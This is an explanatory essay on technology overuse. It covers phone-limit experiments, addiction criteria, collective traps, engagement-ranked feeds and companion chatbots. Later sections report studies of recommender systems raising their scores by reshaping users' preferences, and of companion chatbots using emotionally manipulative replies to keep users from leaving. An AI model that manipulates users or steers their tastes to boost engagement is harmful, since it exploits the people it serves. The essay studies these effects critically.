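The second offer was a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. Changes took effect only the next day, so people couldn't raise a limit while they were using an app. Most could get extra time that day, usually after a wait of 2 to 20 minutes, but some couldn't get any. Setting limits was optional and unpaid, but 89% of those offered the tool set limits tight enough to restrict their usual use, and 78% still had such limits in the last weeks of the study. Use among those offered the tool fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep it for three more weeks.

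This is good evidence that many people want help sticking to their own plans, because someone happy with how much they used Instagram would have ignored the tool. It is weaker evidence that limits free up time, because about half of the time people saved went to other apps on the same phone.

People in the control group also underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day, even though the researchers had just told them their recent average and offered a reward for accurate predictions. The error was only about 4%, so most people had a fair idea of how much they would use their phones, including the use they wanted to avoid.

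### How a plan for 30 minutes becomes 50

Economists often explain this kind of behaviour with present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. In the standard version, which David Laibson applied to saving in 1997, a person choosing now values the results as

u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …)

Here u₀ is what people get today, u₁ what they get tomorrow, and so on. The factor δ, which is close to 1 over short periods, slightly reduces the value of what they get for each further day of delay, while β reduces the value of everything after today. There is no present bias if β is 1, but if it is lower, people make sensible plans for tomorrow and break them when tomorrow arrives.

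Suppose a woman gets 16 cents' worth of enjoyment from her first minute on a video app, and 0.2 cents less from each further minute than from the one before. Each minute also causes 10 cents' worth of tiredness the next day. When she plans the day before, both the enjoyment and the tiredness are in the future, so she weighs them equally. She plans to stop after 30 minutes, when another minute would bring only 10 cents' worth of enjoyment (16 − 0.2 × 30 = 10). But if her β is 0.8, each minute's tiredness counts for only 8 cents once she is using the app, so she stops after 40 minutes (16 − 0.2 × 40 = 8).

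Habit then increases the gap. Suppose that each minute above 30 makes her want to use the app for half a minute longer the next evening. She uses it for 45 minutes on the second evening and 47.5 on the third, and she eventually settles at 50. Present bias directly caused 10 of the 20 extra minutes, and habit added the other 10. By then, she would plan on 40 minutes even if she decided the day before, because the app has become more appealing to her. She would have to keep to her plans for a while before 30 minutes seemed like enough again.

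She still gains from having the app. On the first evening, the 30 planned minutes were worth about 90 cents to her after subtracting the tiredness, while the 10 unplanned minutes cost her about 10 cents overall.

Allcott and colleagues used a slightly different model that makes similar predictions. It replaces β with an extra pull toward each hour of use, which the person feels in the moment but wouldn't have counted in advance. They estimated this pull at $1.09 an hour, and estimated the strength of habit from how quickly the effect of the bonus faded. According to the model, removing temptation would cut use by 24 minutes a day at first, and by 48 minutes once old habits had faded. The study's best-known finding, that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, comes from dividing those 48 minutes by the original 153.

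### How far to trust the 31%

In the experiment, people who could set limits cut their use by 16%. The 31% figure is a reasonable but less certain estimate of how much they would eventually cut. It depends on a model in which the effect of limits grows as habits weaken, but in the experiment the effect shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that people may have become less motivated to use the limits. However, the estimate may also be too low, because they assumed that the tool removed all temptation, when most people could override it by waiting. Most of their alternative assumptions gave a figure above 31%.

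Participants also chose to join, and the surveys walked them through setting limits that matched their own stated ideals. Without that help, the limits would probably have had a smaller effect. *Self-control and demand for commitment in online game playing* (Acland and Chow, 2025) offered players voluntary limits, and only about 25% used them. Demand outside experiments looks lower still, since only 5% of the people who took the first phone survey already used an app to limit their phone use. One reason may be that most built-in tools, such as Apple's Screen Time, let people override a limit immediately.

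The study took place early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when 88% of participants said they were using their phones more. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) return to the same experiment in a policy paper, *Digital addiction*. They point out that short videos have become far more popular since the study. They also stress how much people differ. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

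These results support link 3 of the chain, that some people use a product against their own judgement. They are much weaker evidence for link 4, the loss of agency in other parts of life. People who received the bonus reported concentrating better and being less distracted, but their happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression didn't change significantly. The researchers estimate that overuse costs $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across the United States. They also cite estimates that a single platform can be worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its American users, so people can overuse social media and still be better off with it.

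### When overuse becomes a disorder

Economists call the combination of habit and self-control problems "addiction". Doctors require more than that. The American manual of mental disorders, DSM-5, defines gambling disorder as a pattern of gambling that causes significant distress or impairment and includes at least four of nine signs within a year:

- needing to bet more money to get the same excitement
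- restlessness or irritability when cutting down
- repeated failed attempts to stop or cut back
- preoccupation with gambling
- gambling to cope with distress
- chasing losses
- lying about gambling
- putting a relationship, job or education at risk
- relying on others for money

The World Health Organization's manual, ICD-11, also recognises gaming disorder. A person with this disorder has lost control over gaming, puts it ahead of other interests and daily activities, and keeps playing, or plays more, despite harm. The pattern must seriously impair their life and normally last at least a year. DSM-5 lists internet gaming disorder only as a condition that needs further study.

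Neither manual sets a number of hours. *Gaming and Social Media Addiction in University Students* gives a reason for this. In the study, signs of heavy involvement were common among students whether or not they met the criteria for a disorder. Harmful consequences were rarer but a much better sign of a disorder. About 1.0% of the students met the study's criteria for gaming and 2.9% for social media.

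Neither manual lists social media addiction, as *Relationships between Depression, Fear of Missing Out and Social Media Addiction* notes, and researchers don't agree on what to call it. Chatbot addiction isn't a recognised diagnosis either. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026), which sorts self-reported cases from online forums into types, calls the subject underexplored.

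The clinical psychologist Jacqueline Nesi describes both sides of the dispute over social media addiction in a newsletter quoted in Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026). Some researchers think compulsive social media use resembles recognised addictions closely enough to justify a diagnosis, since people lose control, suffer something like withdrawal and continue despite harm. Others object that the evidence relies on self-reports, that other teams haven't replicated the findings, and that many heavy users function well unless they already had other problems. Nesi thinks "addiction" may be the right word for a small number of people but not for the vast majority. Plaintiffs have nonetheless won verdicts against social media companies on claims of addictive design.

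The lack of a diagnosis doesn't prove there is no disorder. Slot machines date from the 1890s, but the American psychiatric diagnostic manual didn't list pathological gambling until 1980.

But many people who call themselves addicted probably aren't, at least in the clinical sense. Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood surveyed 380 American adults who used Instagram. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its “addictive” nature* (2025), 18% believed they were addicted, but only 2% met the criteria. In a second study of 824 people, Anderson and Wood asked half of them to reflect on their addiction to Instagram before answering questions about their use. That group felt less in control and more guilty than the others. So calling an ordinary habit an addiction may do harm by convincing people that they can't change it. But the average participant was 44,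 and the experiment measured how people felt about their use, not whether they went on to use Instagram more.

The 2% and the 31% are compatible because the 2% is the share of people with severe symptoms, while the 31% is a share of minutes, spread across many people who mostly have a mild problem. Someone who regrets spending 40 minutes a night on videos adds to the 31%, but may be far from meeting the criteria for a diagnosis.

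### Students who would pay for everyone to quit

People can also feel stuck with a product without a self-control problem. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, studied more than 1,000 American college students who used TikTok or Instagram. They first asked how much students would have to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while everyone else stayed. They then asked about a plan for all participating students at the university to deactivate, which they said they would carry out if they could recruit two-thirds of the students there. Students had a reason to answer honestly because their answers could affect what they were paid.

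| Average answer from active users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment wanted to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment wanted to quit when the others are also being paid to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to quit, including themselves | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |

The first row suggests that students value these apps highly, and the third suggests that they would prefer a campus without them. Both can be true because being the only student without TikTok is about $79 worse for the average user than being on a campus where nobody has it. That user is $24 worse off when everyone has TikTok than when nobody does, and would be another $55 worse off if they quit alone. When the researchers asked students why they still used the apps, the most common reason was fear of missing out.

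Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. Every student could use TikTok exactly as much as planned, without regret, and most of them could still wish that it didn't exist. By the definition used here, that isn't compulsive use, because each student's use matches their own judgement of what is best given what everyone else is doing. But a student who would prefer that nobody used TikTok can't bring that about alone, so a time limit on one person's phone doesn't help. An informal agreement to quit would probably fail too, since the average student would still want $39 to stay off TikTok after the others had been paid to leave.

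A trap like this could therefore contribute to a loss of collective control even if link 3 failed completely. It also gives companies a reason to make life worse for people who don't use their products. The Hamilton Project's *Product market traps in social media* (2026) reports that the average amount students would pay to remove TikTok from their campus rose to $43 when non-users were included.

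The students might have answered differently if they had faced a real shutdown. Those asked about Instagram put the chance that the plan would go ahead at about 45%. Only about half of the people who started the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and they may have liked the apps less than those who refused. The Instagram result is also fairly weak, since fewer than half of users would pay to remove it. The researchers ran the same experiment with map apps to check whether students simply disliked technology companies, and the average student did not want everyone to lose those apps.

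Leaving together is also hard to organise. After Australia banned under-16s from major social media platforms, only about one in four 14- and 15-year-olds complied, according to *Why Bans Fail* (2026), a brief from the Becker Friedman Institute. About two-thirds would have had to comply before young teenagers thought complying was worthwhile.

### The same questions about AI

AI can create similar pressure. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (2025), Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues asked parents of teenagers what they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription for their child's schoolwork. When the share of other teenagers using AI rose from 20% to 80%, the average offer rose by more than 60%, or about $11.

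Some of the parents also read about a field experiment in which students who had used AI without restrictions later scored nearly 20% lower on a quantitative reasoning test taken without it. Reading this made the parents more pessimistic about AI's effect on children's skills and raised the share who would prefer a world in which no students could use AI from 44% to 57%, but it hardly changed what they would pay. Only about 20% of parents gave fear of falling behind as their reason, so it isn't the whole explanation, according to ECONtribute's *AI for homework* (2026), a summary from the German research group involved in the study.

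This kind of trap probably matters more for AI used at school and work than for companion apps. A student can fall behind classmates who use AI, but hardly anyone misses out because someone else has a chatbot friend.

For companion apps, it matters more whether use affects the rest of a person's life and becomes a habit. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with the companion app Replika or play word games for at least 10 minutes a day over three weeks. Overall, the chatbot had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships, but people who seek out a companion because they are lonely may respond very differently from people paid to talk to one. The researchers also checked how much each group was still using the chatbot or the games four weeks after the study ended, to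 compare how habit-forming they were. This doesn't show whether the people who continued would rather stop. Testing that would require something like the limits that Allcott and colleagues offered.

Even that test could miss harm to people who resist. *Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) presents a theoretical model of junior researchers tempted to let AI do their work. In the model, AI can make a researcher worse off even if they never use it, because resisting takes effort. A usage log would show no use for that researcher, though they might still pay for a tool that blocked the AI.

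## Social media feeds ranked by engagement

The phone experiments measured how much people overuse social media, but they didn't test which app features cause it. One possible cause is the feed, the stream of posts or videos that a person scrolls through. Early feeds showed posts from the accounts a person followed, newest first. Most platforms now use machine learning to order posts by how likely that person is to respond to them, which is a form of engagement optimization.

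### How ranking works

1. **Gathering candidates.** When someone opens the app, the software collects posts it could show, from accounts the person follows and often from strangers too.
2. **Predicting.** A model trained on past behaviour estimates how likely this person is to respond to each post in various ways.
3. **Scoring.** The software multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results, and puts the posts with the highest scores at the top.
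4. **Retraining.** The company logs what people do next and uses it to update the model.

In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). TikTok's algorithm reportedly predicted how long a person would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment on it.

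Suppose a feed has three posts to choose from and predicts three actions. These numbers are invented.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of lingering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photo | 30% | 2% | 1% |
| Angry political post | 5% | 10% | 4% |
| Bicycle repair video | 8% | 1% | 20% |

If every action has a weight of 1, the photo ranks first with 0.33 points, ahead of the video with 0.29 and the political post with 0.19. If the company raises the weight on replies to 10, the political post ranks first with 1.09 points, ahead of the photo with 0.51 and the video with 0.38. If it raises the weight on lingering to 10 instead, the video ranks first with 2.09. The person's tastes and the predictions are the same in all three cases.

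Companies choose between versions of a ranking algorithm by A/B testing, which means giving different versions to random groups of users and comparing the results. If they always choose the version with the highest retention, the algorithm's weights will gradually shift to favor whatever brings people back.

Retraining can then reinforce the choice. If political posts keep ranking above the repair video, the person will probably reply to a few of them, and those replies will accumulate in the log. The log will have no data on how the person would have responded to the video, because they never saw it.

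### The bowl of chips

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a ranked feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest who empties the bowl may want more chips, or may hope the host will move the bowl out of reach. A host who judges only by how many chips were eaten will refill it either way. In their model, the company cares only about its users' happiness but can see only their behaviour, so any harm comes from misreading users rather than from greed.

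The model splits each user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise the reflective self decides. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as what the user really wants. The model uses four numbers:

- v is the value of an item to the reflective self while its interest lasts.
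- W is the value of spending the same time on something else.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self is still interested in more.
- p is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

Each visit has two phases. The user's real interest lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each of these brings a net gain of v − W. After that the items are worth nothing and each one costs W in lost time, but the user still watches another p/(1 − p) of them on average before one fails to hook the impulsive self. So

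expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected benefit is negative, the reflective self sees this coming and the user stays away altogether.

Suppose a video is worth 2 to someone, the best alternative is worth 1, and q is 0.9, so they actually want to watch ten videos.

| Moreishness (p) | Videos watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
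| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

At a p of 0.8, four of the 14 videos (29%) are unwanted, which is close to the 31% of social media use that Allcott and colleagues attributed to self-control problems. Sessions are longest at a p of about 0.91, when the person watches 20 videos and gains nothing overall. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a company can vary only moreishness, the setting that maximizes engagement always leaves the user with no net benefit. If p rises slightly further, the user quits abruptly, which may be why people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

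But longer sessions can also benefit the person. If the company finds videos that hold the reflective self's interest for longer, so that q is 0.95 and p is 0, the person again watches 20 videos on average but ends up 20 points ahead. The company can't distinguish these two cases from session length alone.

Maximizing engagement can also lower welfare without hooking anyone. A person who wants to pair earphones with a phone is best served by one good video, but will spend longer on the platform if it offers five poor ones. In the model, though, maximizing engagement does users little harm if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. A company could find out which situation it is in by surveying users, or by inserting a suggested break and seeing how many people leave when they reach it.

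This is a theory about how harm could arise, and is not evidence that any particular feed causes it. It also assumes people foresee how long they will stay, which was roughly true in Allcott and colleagues' experiment.

In the model, people quit once an app does them more harm than good, but this protects them less when the alternative gets worse. If all of someone's friends are on the app, an evening without it may be worth less. If W is halved in the example, the same person will put up with sessions of 40 videos before quitting. The students caught in TikTok's product market trap seem to have been in a similar position.

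### What Twitter's algorithm amplified

Milli and colleagues tested how well a real feed matched what its users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person. They also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated both sets, mixed in random order.

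The tweets selected by the algorithm expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely ratings of the chronological tweets varied, and 0.2 is usually considered a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.) They were also more partisan and more hostile towards political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each. After reading them, people felt somewhat worse about their political opponents. Since the chronological tweets came from accounts that participants had chosen to follow, those choices can't fully explain the difference.

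Milli and colleagues also asked people whether they wanted to see tweets like each one they were shown. People rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher than the chronological feed's overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets lower than the chronological feed's, by 0.18. Twitter's internal experiments had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the site. If the feed works like the bowl of chips, we would expect people to spend more time on it even though the tweets are barely better, but a small improvement in every tweet might also be worth some extra time.

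Ranking by what people say they want also has a drawback, because it can show them fewer posts from their political opponents. Milli and colleagues took the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated and picked the ten that person most wanted to see. The resulting feed was less angry and hostile, but mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. The share of political tweets attacking the reader's opponents stayed about the same. With only about 20 tweets to choose from, there may have been few civil posts by opponents to include.

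### Turning the algorithm off, and on

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that academics ran with Meta during the 2020 US election. They moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds, and these users spent substantially less time on the platforms. This is strong evidence for link 2 of the chain, that optimization finds what raises engagement.

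They also saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, but less uncivil content on Facebook. Over three months, none of this significantly changed how polarized they were, what they knew about politics, or their other main political attitudes. A related experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced the amount of content 23,377 Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third. The reduction had no measurable effect on eight measures of attitudes.

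These results could mean that ranking doesn't affect people's political views, or that it had already affected them before the experiments began and turning it off didn't undo the effect. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested these explanations with 4,965 American users of X, formerly Twitter. X let people choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, and before the experiment 76% were using the ranked feed. In summer 2023 the researchers randomly assigned participants to one feed or the other for about seven weeks, so some turned the algorithm on, some turned it off, and the rest kept the feed they already had.

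Switching users from a chronological feed to the ranked one increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25% of those who switched to the ranked feed said that the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological one. Turning the ranked feed off had no statistically significant effect on opinions or engagement, though engagement fell slightly.

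The accounts people followed probably explain part of this. People who turned the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative political activists. Their chronological feeds then contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched, so switching back would not have restored what they used to see. People who turned the algorithm off kept following much the same accounts.

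This makes the results from Facebook and Instagram less reassuring, but it doesn't overturn them. People who had chosen a chronological feed before the experiment may react differently to a ranked one than other users would. The effects were also modest and may be specific to X in 2023. Gauthier and colleagues found that switching feeds in either direction had no significant effect on people's wellbeing, party loyalty or hostility to the other party.

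Other researchers have used browser extensions to run their own ranking algorithms, which doesn't require a company's permission. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to find posts on X that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and moved them up or down the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days. This changed the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one by about 2 degrees on a 100-point scale.

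*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and longer test, run during and after the 2024 US election. For up to six months, 9,386 people saw either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X. One alternative ranked posts higher if they showed qualities such as curiosity, compassion and reasoning, and another also ranked insults and outrage lower. The others added reliable news, or replaced political posts with ones that broke party stereotypes or were likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats.

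Taken together, the five alternatives narrowed the gap in feelings between the parties by about 1.5 degrees. That gap has grown by an average of 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades, so the change would undo about two and a half years of growth. Time spent fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but rose by 19 on X, so a company might be able to make its feed less divisive without losing much engagement. But participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and their wellbeing didn't change. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so people still saw their usual feeds on their phones.

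These experiments were designed mainly to study politics and provide little evidence about links 3 and 4. Facebook users who spent less time on the site when given a chronological feed may have been escaping a compulsion, or they may just have been seeing fewer posts they enjoyed. An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by offering people with each kind of feed the time limits that Allcott and colleagues used, and comparing how much each group wanted them.

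These experiments also can't measure how ranking affects society as a whole. Milli and colleagues point out that an algorithm changes what people post, because they learn what it rewards. When researchers change the feeds of a few thousand people, everyone else keeps writing for the old algorithm, and the participants see those posts.

### Changing people to suit the feed

A recommender system scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can improve by learning more about its users and finding content that suits them. Its score will also rise if users become more predictable, so a more serious worry is that it could do better by changing users to fit the content it shows them.

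*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies changes in the data an algorithm receives that the algorithm itself has caused, which it calls auto-induced distributional shift. These changes can be good, as when a collision alarm changes its own data by preventing crashes. They are a problem when a system improves its score by causing such a shift and nobody intended it to.

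One safeguard is to train a system only on its immediate score, so that it gains nothing from changing people in ways that would raise its later scores. Krueger and colleagues found that this can fail. They built a simple game in which a program that cooperates loses half a point now but gains a full point in the next round. A program trained only on its current score should never cooperate, and with ordinary training almost none did.

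They then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a program at once and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. Cooperation often spread, even though nobody had told any copy to plan ahead. A copy that had cooperated in the previous round started the next one a point ahead, so it was more likely to survive.

If a company A/B tests its feed algorithm and keeps the versions with the best retention after 30 days, it may end up selecting the ones that change users in ways that bring them back. This could happen even if each version is trained only to predict the next click.

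Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. They programmed the simulated readers to become more interested in any topic that appeared at the top, and to use the service less if the top story didn't interest them, so the simulation isn't evidence that real readers behave this way. They tested whether the training method made a difference. Population-based training made the predictions more accurate, but it also changed readers' interests more and the mix of readers faster. Rotating the copies so that none of them benefited from its own earlier choices had worked in the simple game, but it didn't work well here.

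*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared a recommender that maximized immediate engagement with one that used reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over a longer period. The simulated users gradually adopted tastes that matched what they expected to see. The researchers also designed the simulation so that users with certain tastes were more predictable, which meant a recommender could increase engagement by steering users towards those tastes.

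The long-term recommender did this, and the short-sighted one did it to a lesser degree. Carroll and colleagues then scored the items users had chosen against three sets of tastes: those users had at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed under random recommendations. They also trained a third recommender with a penalty for moving users away from the last two sets.

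| Average score, judged by | Short-sighted | Long-term | Long-term with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender was the most manipulative system, but it would have looked like the best if judged only by engagement, which was 31% higher than the short-sighted recommender's. Judged by the users' original tastes, its recommendations were worthless. The penalty fixed most of this and reduced engagement by about 30%.

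These studies all used simulated users, and Carroll and colleagues deliberately built a setting that rewarded manipulation. They wrote in 2022 that the extent of undesirable preference shifts in practice "has yet to be measured". Some of the simulated conditions do exist in practice, since companies including YouTube and Meta have worked on recommenders that use reinforcement learning. The closest evidence from a deployed system is the experiment on X, where the algorithm changed whom people followed and what they thought. But the experiment didn't test whether those people became easier to predict or please, or whether X's training had rewarded the change. Their opinions may have shifted simply because the algorithm showed them more conservative posts.

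To tell whether a feed had reshaped people's tastes in this way, researchers would need a record of what those people wanted before they started using it, or a comparable group who never used it. Offering users time limits wouldn't reveal the change.

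## Companion apps: chatbots trained and scripted to keep users talking

Chai Research runs a companion app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Outsiders usually have to guess what a company trained its feed to do, but Chai published its method. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) explains how Chai made its chatbots hold people's attention for longer and how it tested the results on its own customers.

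Other companies did this before Chai. Knox, Bradford and colleagues point out in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) that the makers of XiaoIce, a companion chatbot with millions of users, had explicitly optimized it for engagement by 2020. But Chai's paper is the clearest published example of link 1 of the chain, a company optimizing a chatbot for engagement, and its experiments also test link 2.

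### How Chai trained for longer conversations

Irvine and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, an openly available language model, on novels because training on ordinary conversations had produced bland replies. They judged the chatbot mainly by mean conversation length, the average number of messages a user sends in a session. A few very long sessions can raise this mean a lot. For example, if three sessions contain 4, 10 and 40 messages, the mean is 18.

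They then needed a reward model to tell engaging replies from dull ones. They took the grades from chat logs instead of paying people to grade replies. A reply counted as good if the user sent at least K more messages after it, and as bad otherwise. With K set to 2, a session with ten replies produces eight good ones and two bad ones, regardless of their content.

The reward model learned to predict these labels. Its score for the chatbot's reply at turn i is

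R(rᵢ) = P(yᵢ = 1 | rᵢ, u₁…uᵢ, r₁…rᵢ₋₁)

Here yᵢ is 1 if the reply counts as good, and the u's and r's are the user's messages and the chatbot's earlier replies. So the score is the estimated probability that the user will keep talking, given the conversation so far. Reward models are usually trained on people's opinions of replies, but this method doesn't use any.

To raise this score, Chai had the chatbot write several replies to each message, normally four, and showed the user only the one that scored highest. Chai did not retrain the chatbot itself. Suppose a user writes that they have had an awful day at work and are exhausted. The four replies might score as follows (the example is invented).

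| Possible reply | Score |
|---|---|
| You should get some sleep. Things will look better tomorrow. | 0.52 |
| I'm sorry, that sounds really hard. | 0.68 |
| What happened? Was it your boss again? | 0.86 |
| Mine was awful too. I'll tell you why if you promise not to laugh. | 0.91 |

The user sees the fourth reply. The first may be the best advice, but it comes last because people who take it log off.

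Choosing replies this way can greatly change what users see without changing the chatbot itself. If one in ten of the replies the chatbot generates is a teasing hook like the fourth, and hooks always score highest, users will get a hook 34% of the time when there are four replies to choose from (1 − 0.9⁴) and 81% of the time when there are 16. This can happen even if nobody at the company asked for hooks or knows about them.

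The labels also penalize goodbyes. People tend to leave after reading "Sleep well", so a reward model trained on them will probably learn to give that reply a low score and a higher one to a reply that restarts the conversation.

### Longer conversations and returning users

Chai tested each reward model on a random group of users and compared them with a group whose chatbot had none. The gain in conversation length grew by about 11 percentage points with each tenfold increase in training data. It reached 50% with 24 million examples and showed no sign of levelling off, though some of it came from letting the reward model read more of each conversation. Making the reward model ten times larger added only 5 points. An app with many users collects this kind of data automatically, so companies with the most popular apps have an advantage in making them more engaging.

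The abstract reports gains in conversation length of up to 70%, but the largest gain in the detailed results is 54%, and about 17 points of that came from switching to a different version of the underlying chatbot. Parts of the paper are still a rough draft, with a few numbers marked "X".

Irvine and colleagues also followed groups of at least 10,000 new users for 30 days. They compared reward models that predicted three different things, including whether the user would press the "retry" button to ask for a different reply.

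| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't press retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10% of users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30% increase would make it 13%.

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most produced the smallest gain in retention. The one that avoided replies users rejected produced about twice that gain while hardly lengthening conversations. This suggests that much of the gain in retention came from better replies, which is how a company ought to win customers. It also suggests that prolonging a conversation is a poor way to bring users back later.

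The experiments are strong evidence for link 2, because the groups were large and randomly assigned and the effects were clear, but they don't test link 3. Irvine and colleagues assumed that people who talk for longer are enjoying themselves. They didn't measure wellbeing, sleep or regret, or ask whether users had meant to talk for so long. Their closest measure of satisfaction was a star rating, which the app requested for 5% of replies. Users gave the top rating 84% of the time, and a reward model trained to predict top ratings had no clear effect on conversation length.

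Cost also kept Chai from choosing among more than four replies at a time. Choosing from 16 lengthened conversations by another 14%, but writing them took four times as much computing. Each extra second that users waited for a reply shortened conversations by about 3%.

### What happens when users say goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot instead of just closing the app. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found farewells in 12% to 23% of conversations in three sets of chat logs, and in more than half of the longest conversations. A goodbye shows that the user is about to leave, and a feed has no signal as direct.

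They then had GPT-4o play a user on six popular companion apps, exchange four messages with a chatbot and say goodbye. It did this 200 times on each app. Two of the researchers read the 1,200 replies to these goodbyes and marked those that used emotional manipulation to delay the user.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
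| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps was 37.4%. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and about a fifth implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot. Others pressed the user to answer a question, hinted at something the user would miss by leaving, or described physically holding the user back. A few ignored the user's goodbye.

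It isn't clear whether anyone designed these replies. They could come from a script, from training on engagement, or from the romance and drama in the models' training text. On several of the apps, the researchers talked to popular role-play characters, some of them created by users, and some replies may just fit the character's role, such as that of a possessive boyfriend. Chai had published a method that penalized goodbyes, yet it had the lowest rate of these replies among the five apps that gave them. It may have changed its training by then. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, gave none, so a companion app can let people leave without such replies.

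To test whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie gave either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies based on the audit. People could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. Separately, 1,137 people read one of these replies in a chat on a fictional app and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using it.

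| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user by the arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains of getting no answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

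De Freitas and colleagues summarize the effect as up to 14 times more engagement after the goodbye. The baseline is very small, so even the most effective reply delayed people by only 82 seconds. Someone who received that reply ten times a day would lose about 14 minutes, if it kept working.

Participants also rated how they felt when they read Jessie's reply. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after hearing that there was one more thing to say. Anger helped explain the extra messages after all five manipulative replies, because some people stayed to tell the chatbot off. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effect. In another experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply raised average curiosity from 51 to 68 out of 100, while the enjoyment people expected from continuing stayed at about 57. The reply worked equally well after 5-minute and 15-minute conversations.

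Politeness mattered too. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people sent at least one more message after saying they were leaving. In about three-quarters, the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they were polite about it. After a chatbot metaphorically grabbed one person by the arm, that person suggested talking again after 8 pm.

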